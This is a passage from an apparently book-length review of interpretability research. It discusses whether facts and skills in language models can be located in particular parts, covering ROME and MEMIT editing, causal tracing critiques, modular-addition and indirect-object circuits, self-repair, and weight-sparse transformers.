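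Meng and colleagues then tried to write false facts into a single MLP block. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the block's second weight matrix *W* as an associative memory, like the four-weight one but with about ten million weights in GPT-2 XL. The key *k*\* stands for the subject. It is the vector of neuron outputs at the subject's last token, averaged over short random texts that end with the subject. The value *v*\* comes from a search for an output vector that makes the model give the new answer, while a penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "The Space Needle is a". The edit is then:

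change in *W* = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

The matrix *C* summarises the keys that the block usually receives. Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. If every direction were equally common among those keys, *C* would cancel out and leave the simple rank-one rule. Otherwise, it shifts the edit away from directions that many other keys share, which limits the damage to other facts.

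For the main comparison, they compiled a set of false statements called CounterFact and tested 7,500 of them on GPT-2 XL. The first two columns below give the percentage of cases in which the model assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one. The last column gives the percentage in which it still assigned a higher probability to the true answer for similar subjects, which the edit should not have affected.

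| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| no edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning taught the model the new fact but corrupted many neighbouring facts, and the knowledge-neuron edit hardly worked in this model. ROME did well on all three measures. Some edits also changed the model's free-form writing. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described him as the inventor of the first vaccine. It still gave the physicist Robert Millikan's field as astronomy, as it had before the edit.

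ROME also worked best at the subject's last token, and its edits carried over best to paraphrases when made around layer 18, within the range identified by tracing. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the facts were located there. But the search for *v*\* accepts any vector that produces the new answer, so an edit could succeed even if the old answer came from another layer.

ROME changes one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), writes many facts at once and spreads each over a range of MLP layers. It first calculates the change to make to the residual stream at the last layer of the range, then modifies the layers one by one so that each contributes a roughly equal share. This is convenient for editing, but the ability to write a fact across several layers gives little support to the idea that each fact is stored in a single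 place.

### The traced layer is no better to edit

If tracing shows where a fact is stored in a model, an edit should work best at the layer where the trace of that fact is strongest. Hase and colleagues tested this prediction on GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters and 28 layers, using 652 facts that it already got right. For each fact and layer, they compared the share of the lost probability that restoring the layer brought back with the share of the possible improvement that a ROME edit at that layer achieved.

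At layer 6, which ROME edits by default in this model, the correlation was −0.13, so edits did slightly worse where the trace was stronger. The correlation was close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Many facts had their strongest traces in layers 1–3 or 16–20, well outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, but the edits still worked.

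Part of this result may be a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there was very little variation for tracing to predict. But they found much the same when they scored paraphrases and neighbouring facts, and when they used other editing methods to amplify or erase facts. Across these variants, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. Tracing never explained more than another 3.2%, although much of the variance remained. It explained the most in an artificial task where the edited model had to produce the true answer from a noisy subject, as in causal tracing itself.

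Meng and colleagues had compared averages, and on average the middle layers do well in both tracing and editing. The averages did not show that, for any particular fact, the trace was almost no help in choosing which layer to edit.

Hase and colleagues offer a possible explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Every layer adds to the same running total, so one layer's strong push towards the new answer can override what several others contribute. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applied ROME to a language model that isn't a transformer, cites their warning as a reason for testing edits at many layers and in several kinds of matrix.

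### Edits that stop short of the fact

Other critics have questioned whether the editors were changing facts at all. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the knowledge-neuron method to grammar and found that it worked just as well. In BERT, the method picked out the same neuron for every pairing of "these" or "those" with a plural noun, but never for "this" or "that". Zeroing the neuron also made "two", "both" and "several" less likely, though the search had not included these words.

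But "scattered" also became less likely, even though English grammar allows "scattered rioting". The word is just more common with plurals. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons reflect which words tend to appear together, and so hold "token expression patterns", not knowledge. Editing them changed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a grammatical and an ungrammatical word.

A defender of localisation could accept most of this, because a single neuron that shifts a whole class of plural words is a fairly good example of a located function. But "knowledge neuron" is a poor name, since the same procedure finds equally compact sites for something that isn't a fact.

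Niu and colleagues also tested the editing method ROME. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. On larger sets, more than 96% of edits succeeded on the original wording, but they report much lower success when they reversed the statement or used a synonym.

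An edit should also change the facts that follow from it. If it moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, for example, the model should also place the tower in Italy. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) calls these consequences ripple effects. It introduced a benchmark for them, RippleEdits, and found that leading editing methods often failed to produce them. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) report results for 120 RippleEdits edits in *The Anatomy of an Edit*. In LLaMA2-7B, ROME succeeded on 99% of the edited statements and 73% of statements that used another name for the subject, but on only 20% and 4% in two tests of multi-step reasoning. MEMIT scored 18% and 3% on the same two tests.

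These failures may not count against localisation, because the model may have separate associations for the tower's city and its country. Meng and colleagues had already warned that the two directions of a fact need two edits. ROME could then have found the right place for something much narrower than what people mean by a fact. The failures would count against localisation if the model normally derived all such answers from one stored item that the edit had missed. The models may also be bad at this kind of reasoning however they learn the new fact. When Cao and colleagues supplied the fact in the prompt without changing the weights, LLaMA2-7B got only 6% and 0% on the same two tests. It also did badly with alternative names, so the prompting method may partly explain the low scores. Researchers were still proposing remedies in 2026, for example in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge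 Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*.

### Random heads worked too

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the logic of editing experiments directly. They started from an apparent success by Li and colleagues, who had trained probes on a language model's attention heads to tell truthful answers from false ones, then selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. Adding a "truthful" vector to the outputs of those heads made the model's answers more truthful.

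Wang and Veitch repeated this on Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads (32 in each of 32 layers), using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. A judge model scored each answer for both truthfulness and informativeness, so the model couldn't score well by giving noncommittal answers. For comparison, they applied the same method to 16 heads drawn at random, and repeated the draw 16 times. The probed heads did much better (*p* = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and the random ones often had no noticeable effect. Many researchers would have stopped there and reported that truthfulness is located in 16 heads.

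But the method computes its vectors from the same activations that the probes use. At a head where the probe does badly, the vector will probably be mostly noise, and the edit may fail for that reason alone. A fair comparison needs the best possible edit at each location. To look for it, Wang and Veitch trained the edits to make truthful answers more probable than false ones, and restricted them to adding vectors through the chosen heads.

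Training edits to the 16 probed heads worked about as well as training the output weights of every head in the model. Alone, this result would be even stronger evidence for the location, but trained edits to the same random sets of heads that had failed before often worked just as well.

Editing sixteen heads might be enough to make a model do almost anything, so the researchers also tested edits to single heads. They drew 24 heads at random and trained an edit for each. For five of them, the edit matched the fully trained model, and none of those five heads had high probing accuracy. If the sample is at all representative, editing any one of roughly two hundred heads in the model would work as well. A researcher who tested only one of those heads could have concluded that truthfulness is located there.

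The probed heads kept a slight advantage when the model ranked given answers instead of generating its own. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may have more to do with what the model "knows" than with what it generates, though they don't regard this as rigorous evidence of localisation either.

The single-head edit is not quite as local as it sounds. As Wang and Veitch describe the method, the trained edit adds its vector through one head, but the strength of the addition can depend on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. Truthfulness is also a general habit, so results about it may not carry over to a single fact such as the location of a tower.

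Wang and Veitch also say that localisation "clearly fails" in their example, which is a stronger claim than their experiment supports. A trained edit can introduce a new influence at a head that previously did nothing relevant, so the success of edits at random heads doesn't show that the probed heads were unimportant in the original model. Ablating both groups of heads in that model would be a better test. The experiment does show that a successful edit is very weak evidence of location unless the same effort fails elsewhere. This also applies to ROME, because its value vector comes from a similar search for whatever works.

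### Recall in stages

While model editing researchers argued about layers, others tried to follow the whole process of recall instead of looking for one site. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-2 and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts for each model and only facts that the models got right. One prompt was "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple".

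Only attention can move information between positions, so the researchers blocked attention from the last position to the subject. They did this over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 or five in GPT-J, and moved the window through the network. In the middle to upper layers, this cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt ("is owned by") cut it by 35–45%, in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive information about the relation before information about the subject.

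Geva and colleagues next examined what the subject's vector contains by the time the last position uses it. They applied the unembedding to it, as in the logit lens, and took the top 50 tokens. For "Iron Man" these included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". By the upper layers, nearly half of the top tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, compared with 4% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J for the average of the subject's starting vectors. They then switched off the attention or MLP outputs in ten layers at a time and found that the early MLP blocks supplied most of this information.

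Recall in their account has three steps:

1. Early MLP blocks add many attributes of the subject to the vector at its last token.
2. Attention brings information about the relation to the last position.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to pick out the right attribute and copy it over.

The researchers observed the third step in about 70% of predictions. The heads that picked out the attribute often had links between subjects and attributes in their own weights, so they did more than pass information along. To say where this model stores the owner of Beats Music, one would have to name at least two kinds of component that do different jobs.

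*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) adds that several mechanisms contribute to the same answer, and that none may be enough alone. Suppose a model has five possible tokens to choose from. One mechanism responds to the Eiffel Tower and adds 2 to the scores of "Paris", "France" and "iron". Another responds to "in the city of" and adds 2 to "Paris", "Rome" and "London". Only "Paris" gets both, so its score is 4, and softmax gives it a probability of 65%. Removing either mechanism lowers "Paris" to 31%, level with two other tokens.

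Ablating either mechanism would show that the answer depends on it, but neither holds the fact by itself, and the second contains nothing about the Eiffel Tower. The answer comes from the overlap between the two. Additive recall is therefore evidence against storing a fact at a single site, but not against explaining a fact by its parts.

### Later models and later edits

The stages also differ between families of models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the importance of early MLP blocks in GPT-style models, but finds that recall depends more on attention in models based on Qwen, a Chinese family of open models. Neither pattern therefore describes how all transformers store knowledge.

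Cao and colleagues studied where a successful edit takes effect. They compared models before and after such edits and calculated how much each layer's attention and MLP outputs directly changed the log-probability of the old and new answers. They tested ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and a method that puts the new fact in the prompt, in GPT2-XL and LLaMA2-7B. In every case, attention in the middle and late layers did most to promote the new answer, and attention and MLP blocks together suppressed the old one.

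ROME doesn't change the attention weights, yet the effect of its edits shows up in attention's contribution to the output. Staged recall predicts this. ROME writes the new answer into the vector at the subject's last token, and attention has to carry it from there to the end of the prompt. The measure that Cao and colleagues use counts only direct contributions to the output, so it attributes the answer to attention rather than to the component that ROME edited.

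They used these results to design an editor, MEGA, which leaves the weights alone and adjusts activations while the model runs. On CounterFact statements in GPT2-XL, it matched ROME on the edited wording and beat it on paraphrases, 93% to 80%. So localisation can be useful for editing when researchers look at what a successful edit changes instead of where the original fact appeared. But this version of MEGA intervenes in layers 15 to 40 of a 48-layer model, more than half of the network. It also didn't solve the ripple problem, scoring 7% and 25% on the two reasoning tests in LLaMA2-7B.

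Erasing a fact may depend more on knowing its location than overwriting it does, since a new answer can override the old one wherever the edit is made. Dai and colleagues tried erasing whole relations from BERT by zeroing the output weights of 20 neurons. When they erased places of birth, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose from 1,450 to 2,996 on that relation and by only about 1% on all others. Erasing places of work raised perplexity on other relations by 10%. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) extends the approach to models that also process images. It reports strong suppression of the chosen knowledge with little damage to the rest. A rival method did even less damage but suppressed the chosen knowledge less.

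These results suggest that localisation can help with removal, but the erasure tests by Hase and colleagues don't support this. When they trained GPT-J to stop giving the true answer, tracing the fact still gave almost no help in choosing the layer. A model can also stop stating a fact without losing it. If some attention heads have their own links between subjects and attributes, clearing the MLP blocks could leave part of the fact behind, and a different prompt might still bring it out.

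### Can a poor guide to editing be a true account of recall?

Hase and colleagues themselves offer a good defence of causal tracing against the editing results. Tracing looks for where a run carries information about the fact, while editing requires finding where a change to the weights will best alter the answer. Tracing can therefore succeed at the first task without helping with the second. Similarly, a firm might trace a wrong address on its letters to one clerk's card index, yet find it easier to correct the envelopes in the post room.

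This reply also weakens the case for tracing, though. Meng and colleagues presented ROME's success as confirmation of what tracing had found. If edits work at nearly every layer, success at the traced layer confirms very little, and defenders can't count edits there as evidence while dismissing edits at other layers as answers to another question. A little of the evidence still stands, because ROME did better at the subject's last token than at other tokens, and the results of Hase and colleagues concern the choice of layer, not token.

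Even without the evidence from edits, interventions in unedited models support the account fairly well. Meng and colleagues restored clean vectors after adding noise, while Geva and colleagues blocked attention and switched off layers. These methods can go wrong in different ways, but both groups concluded that GPT-2 and GPT-J gather information about a subject at its last token, mostly through MLP blocks, and that attention then moves it to the end of the prompt. They disagree somewhat about which MLP layers matter most.

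But this explains how the models recall facts in general. The same blocks are involved for the Space Needle, Beats Music and thousands of other subjects, so finding them doesn't locate any one fact. To support the narrower claim that tracing locates individual facts, researchers would have to use it to make correct predictions about those facts in a test that doesn't involve editing. They could trace a fact using one wording and predict which small set of components the model needs for that fact but not for its neighbours. They could then ablate those components, test the model with a different wording, and compare the results with those from ablating random sets of the same size.

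## When has a behaviour been traced to particular parts?

The best evidence for localisation comes from small skills, such as adding two numbers or choosing the right name to finish a sentence. These skills follow rules, so researchers can propose a procedure for each one and check whether the network carries out every step. They have much less to check for a fact such as the Eiffel Tower's location, which doesn't follow from any rule.

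### Addition on a circle

Modular addition gives the remainder after dividing *a* + *b* by a fixed number *p*, as on a clock, where four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons to do this with *p* = 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible sums for training and the rest for testing.

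The network soon got all the training sums right but did badly on sums it had not seen. Its accuracy on those climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this late, abrupt generalisation grokking.

From the weights and activations, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds:

1. It places each number on several circles. On the circle with frequency *k*, the number *a* sits at the angle 2π*ka*/*p*, and the network represents it by the cosine and sine of that angle.
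2. The attention heads and the MLP block multiply these values together and combine the products, using the rule cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and the matching rule for sines. This gives the cosine and sine of 2π*k*(*a* + *b*)/*p*, so adding the numbers has become adding angles.
3. For every possible answer *c*, the output weights use the same kind of rule to compute cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*).
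4. The score for *c* is a weighted sum of these cosines over the different frequencies.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. Because *p* is prime, that happens here only when *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of *p*, which is exactly when *c* is the right answer. Take *a* = 3, *b* = 4 and *p* = 5. The sum is 7, which leaves a remainder of 2. For *c* = 2, the angle is 2π*k* × 5/5, or *k* full turns, so the cosine is 1 at every frequency. The other candidates do worse:

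| Candidate *c* | Cosine at *k* = 1 | Cosine at *k* = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

One frequency would be enough in principle, but with *p* = 113 the best wrong answer would score 0.998, which is hard to tell from the right answer's score of 1. Combining several frequencies leaves a much wider gap, because their waves all peak together only at the right answer. The trained network used five of the 56 available frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

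### Removing frequencies instead of neurons

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing frequencies from the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five considerably raised the network's loss (its error, measured by how little probability it gives the right answer). Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%.

The account also implies that the output weights should use only ten directions in the MLP activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. When the researchers kept only those ten directions, the loss halved. Removing them instead raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing evenly among the 113 answers. The researchers also replaced the outputs of 433 of the 512 neurons with values from a short formula that used a single frequency for each neuron, and the loss rose by only 3%.

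I find the improvements more convincing than the damage. Almost any careless ablation can break a network, but if the description of the algorithm were wrong, it is hard to see how the network would become more accurate when the researchers removed everything the description left out.

Knowing the five frequencies also let them trace what happened during training. They measured how well the network did with only those frequencies, and how well it did on the training sums without them. In the first 1,400 passes, it memorised the training sums without using the frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it gradually came to rely on them, although its loss on unseen sums stayed flat. Then, until about pass 14,000, weight decay (a pressure during training that keeps weights small) removed the memorised answers, and performance on unseen sums suddenly improved. The sudden improvement therefore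 followed a gradual change inside the network. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks never grokked.

The algorithm uses only five frequencies, but at least 433 of the 512 neurons take part in it, along with the weights that feed numbers in and read answers out. No part of the network is dedicated to a single sum, such as 3 + 4, because all 12,769 sums are computed using the same five frequencies. Each frequency can, however, be traced to particular neurons. For example, the researchers assigned 44 neurons to frequency 14, and those neurons affect the output almost entirely through that frequency.

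Other networks don't always use the same version of the algorithm. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds a similar use of waves in an image-generating model that adds numbers shown as pictures. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier results in which different training settings produced different mechanisms, and simple MLP networks used every available frequency while transformers used far fewer.

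*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a network's solution to modular multiplication also involves only a few frequencies, provided researchers describe it with waves over exponents instead of waves over the numbers themselves. When *p* is prime, every number from 1 to *p* − 1 is the remainder of a power of some fixed number after division by *p*. With *p* = 5, the powers of 2 leave remainders of 1, 2, 4 and 3, so 3 × 4 can be written as 2³ × 2², or 2⁵, which leaves a remainder of 2. Multiplying numbers therefore means adding their exponents. Earlier solutions that researchers derived using waves over the numbers needed all the frequencies at once, which made multiplication look like a counterexample. A researcher who had stopped at that analysis could have wrongly reported that the skill had no compact description.

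### Twenty-six heads for one kind of sentence

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They call the task indirect object identification because the right answer, "Mary", is the indirect object. GPT-2 small is a general language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, and it wasn't trained specifically for this task. Across 100,000 sentences from 15 templates, it gave a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

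A simple procedure solves the task: list the names so far, cross out any that appear twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues propose that 26 attention heads carry out this procedure.

| Heads | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token, induction and previous token heads | 9 | at the second "John", signal that the name has appeared before, and where |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | carry that signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
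| Name movers | 3 | attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | push against the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | copy the name when researchers disable the name movers |

(Induction heads continue a sequence that has appeared earlier in the text, though here they serve mainly to report a position.)

The researchers worked backwards from the output using path patching, a variant of activation patching. Path patching replaces a head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along a chosen route to a chosen destination. The researchers first found the heads that affected the final scores directly, then the heads that affected those heads, and so on. They also passed names through the weights of the three name movers. The same name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time,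 compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Plausible explanations of what attention heads do are easy to invent, so Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. All three use the gap between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John", which averages 3.56 in the intact model.

Faithfulness measures whether the circuit can do the task alone. The test replaced the activity of all other heads with averages over sentences with unrelated names, which removes information about who did what but keeps the grammar. The gap shrank by 0.46, leaving 87% of it.

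Completeness asks whether the circuit includes everything the model uses for the task. Suppose a model has two separate circuits and either can produce the answer. One of them alone would pass the faithfulness test, and a researcher might never notice the other. To catch this, one removes the same set of heads *K* from both the circuit and the whole model and compares what is left:

incompleteness = |gap of (circuit without *K*) − gap of (model without *K*)|

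This difference should be small for every *K*. It was small when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or a whole class, such as all the name movers. But when they searched for sets that maximised it, they found differences of up to 3.09, nearly the whole original gap. The circuit therefore fails the hardest version of the test, though most of the sets that produced these large differences had no obvious meaning.

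A circuit is minimal if every head in it matters. To test this, the researchers looked, for each head, for a set of other heads whose removal would make its contribution visible. Every head changed the gap by at least 1% of the gap's original size, but that is a low threshold, and some heads contributed little more.

Measuring only faithfulness can lead a researcher to prefer the worse circuit. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was more faithful than the 26-head circuit, with a gap within 0.1 of the full model's, but it failed the completeness test even with random sets of heads.

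Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model rules out repeated names, mentioning Mary twice should make it more likely to choose the wrong name. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and the share of cases in which the model favoured the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have found this trick without the circuit.

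Wang and colleagues say that the circuit is 1.1% of the model, but they count each head separately at each token position. By heads alone, it is 26 out of 144, or 18%. They also left the MLP blocks running throughout. The model could not do the task without the first MLP block. It could do the task without any one of the later blocks, but not without all of them together. The result is better described as 26 heads that do the routing, while the MLP blocks do something necessary that nobody has yet explained.

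### When other parts take over

Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once to check that they hadn't missed any copies. To their surprise, the gap shrank by only 5%, because backup heads had started copying the name instead. Researchers call this compensation self-repair, and it is a serious objection to finding important parts by ablation.

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused the self-repair. Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it doesn't learn to rely on any of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. They ablated one layer at a time while the model recalled facts from CounterFact, and measured how much each later layer's direct contribution to the answer's score changed. The 70% compensation that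 Heimersheim and Nanda cite is from the middle layers, where the effect was strongest.

Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the score of the right answer, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.3. This can happen in two ways. A later head may have contributed nothing while the first was working, and now add 0.7 in its place. Or a later MLP block may have been subtracting 0.7 in response to the head, and stopped when the head was removed. Ablation understates the head's role in the first case, where the head was supplying 1.0, but correctly measures its net contribution of 0.3 in the second. McGrath and colleagues found both effects, and the reduced subtraction mattered more in deeper layers.

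Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair on ordinary text, removing single heads instead of whole layers. They found it in several families of models, but it was incomplete and very erratic. A model might restore most of a head's effect on one token and none on the next, and sometimes it did better without the head. Part of the cause is that a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before computing its final scores. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this might account for about 30% of self-repair, though they treat the number as a rough guide.

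They defend circuit research by arguing that researchers mostly need to know whether a part matters, not exactly how much. A few parts matter far more than the rest, so they will usually still stand out even if self-repair hides a large share of their effects. This seems reasonable when repair is partial, but it fails when repair is nearly complete, as it was for the name movers, and it helps little with borderline parts. Wang and colleagues found the name movers because path patching measured these heads' direct effect on the output without letting later heads respond.

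To interpret a small effect from ablation, researchers therefore have to check what the later parts did. They may also have to remove several parts together, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parts. Wang and colleagues could only sample the subsets of 26 heads because there are about 67 million.

When a network keeps producing a behaviour after losing the parts that normally produce it, the substitutes are also particular parts, and Wang and colleagues listed eight of them. Self-repair therefore need not mean that the behaviour belongs to the whole network. Rushing and Nanda add that these backup heads sometimes copy names during ordinary runs on other text, and that they can be made to copy names by giving them the residual stream that the regular name movers receive. They suggest that several heads can do the same copying, and that the first to do it normally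 leaves a signal that it has been done. If so, the label "backup" comes from studying one kind of sentence. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether the heads responsible for the answer are the ones that produced it or the ones that would have produced it otherwise.

In many newer models, layers also counteract each other when the network is intact. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, what each layer added tended to partly oppose what the previous layer had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 means exactly opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones). They interpret this as each layer adding tentative features that the next layer partly cancels. If that is right, finding a feature in one layer's output doesn't mean that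 the network goes on to use it. GPT-2, in which researchers found the best-known circuit, is one of the two families without the effect, so it may be easier to analyse part by part than its successors.

### From 117 million parameters to 70 billion

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried the same methods on a Chinchilla model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. GPT-2 small has about 117 million parameters. They studied how the model answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by naming the letter A, B, C or D. They examined only how it gets from the right answer to the right letter, not how it knows the answer. The smaller Chinchilla models can't do this. When it had to give the letter, the seven-billion-parameter version scored 26%, barely above chance, while the large one scored 68%.

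Lieberum and colleagues ranked all the heads and MLP blocks by their direct effect on the score of the correct letter. The top 45 (32 heads and 13 MLP blocks) supplied 80% of the total positive effect. When the researchers copied the activations of these 45 from one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the letter that was correct for the first question. So the standard methods worked on a much larger model, where less than 1% of the heads did most of the final step. But these 45 parts are only the end of the circuit. The researchers traced a few of the heads that feed into them, and their diagram of the rest includes untested connections.

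Among the 45 were the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer and copy it. Lieberum and colleagues found that three dimensions were enough to describe how these heads matched the end of the prompt to the correct label, with no loss of performance. They guessed that these dimensions represented something like "the *n*th item in a list".

If that description is right, it should still work when the prompt's formatting or labels change. Replacing line breaks with semicolons, or deleting the introductory sentence, made no real difference. With random capital letters such as O, E, B and P in place of A, B, C and D, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. With the labels 1 to 4, the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing, but the whole model did badly on that format, so this is a weak test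 of the explanation.

The heads were easy to find, but working out what they computed was much harder. The first description was roughly right for the original questions. However, the heads turned out to combine a general representation of list position with something specific to the letters A to D. A researcher who never changed the labels would have had no reason to doubt the simpler description.

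### Training a network to keep its parts separate

The networks discussed so far came from ordinary training, which does nothing to make them easy to take apart. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI changed the training to force most of a model's weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero, until about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread one concept across many parts of the network.

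Researchers trained sparse models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it when they froze the rest of the model at its average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

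The circuit for closing strings is small enough to describe completely. It has 12 nodes (neurons, attention channels, and points where components read from or write to the stream) and nine connections between them. In the first MLP block, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the position where the string must end. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, of which the circuit uses nine, so even these components presumably serve other behaviours too.

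The researchers used the circuit for nested lists to predict an unexpected failure. To decide how many brackets to close, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. This average falls as the text gets longer, so a long enough list should make the model get the nesting depth wrong. Long lists did cause this error in the complete model, and also in ordinary models of similar ability. The second result is encouraging because it suggests that a circuit found in a sparse model can reveal something about models not trained to be readable.

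*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, far more than in a normal network. One weight can still play different roles in several circuits, though. So whether it makes sense to ask what a particular weight does may depend on how the network was trained.

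With the number of weights held fixed, making a model sparser made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Larger models improved the trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They call sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. They have started to train sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with translators between the two sets of activations, so that the sparse models might explain the ordinary ones. They describe the results as preliminary. In *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) argue for designing networks, and even computer hardware, around local parts. They cite evidence that this can be done with little loss of performance, but only on small tasks.

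*Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a more direct method. Gradient routing blocks some of the weight changes a training example would normally cause, so that certain data can update only a chosen region of the network. For instance, a developer could let texts about viruses change only one set of neurons, then later delete those neurons in the hope of removing that knowledge.

The method controls where the updates go, but this doesn't guarantee control over where the knowledge ends up. In the four-weight memory, suppose training on fact 1 may change only the left column and training on fact 2 only the right. Each row has two weights and must satisfy two equations, so if training succeeds, it must arrive at the same four weights as before, [[2, 1], [2, −1]]. Deleting the left column then makes the memory return (1, −1) for fact 1 and (−1, 1) for fact 2, so both facts are lost even though every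 update went to its assigned column. To store the facts separately, the network needs spare capacity or some freedom to represent its inputs differently.

In a language model, unlabelled text could also teach the same knowledge to the rest of the network. To test this convincingly, researchers would delete the region, check that the chosen knowledge has gone and other abilities remain, and then measure how quickly the knowledge returns with a little retraining. Quick recovery would suggest that much of it was stored elsewhere in the network. They should also compare the results with a model that never saw the chosen data, and count any general ability the routed model lost during training as a drawback of the method.

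Even with these doubts, the sparse models count against the version of the argument from distributed storage that says it is a mistake to ask where a network keeps a skill. If it were a mistake, no change in training could make the answer more precise. Yet Gao and colleagues' training made the circuits about 16 times smaller at the same level of performance. How localised a skill is must therefore be a real property that varies between networks. This doesn't show that skills in ordinary models are highly localised, and the comparison suggests that they are much less localised than in sparse models.

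### What the successes have in common

All of these behaviours are narrow. The modular addition task consists of 12,769 sums, Wang and colleagues used 15 sentence templates, and each of the Python tasks is a choice between two continuations. The researchers also mostly picked cases that looked promising. Lieberum and colleagues used six subjects on which the model did particularly well, and Gao and colleagues chose three circuits for detailed study because they looked simple. These cases show that a behaviour can be traced to particular parts, but they are weak evidence of how often an attempt would succeed on a behaviour chosen at random.

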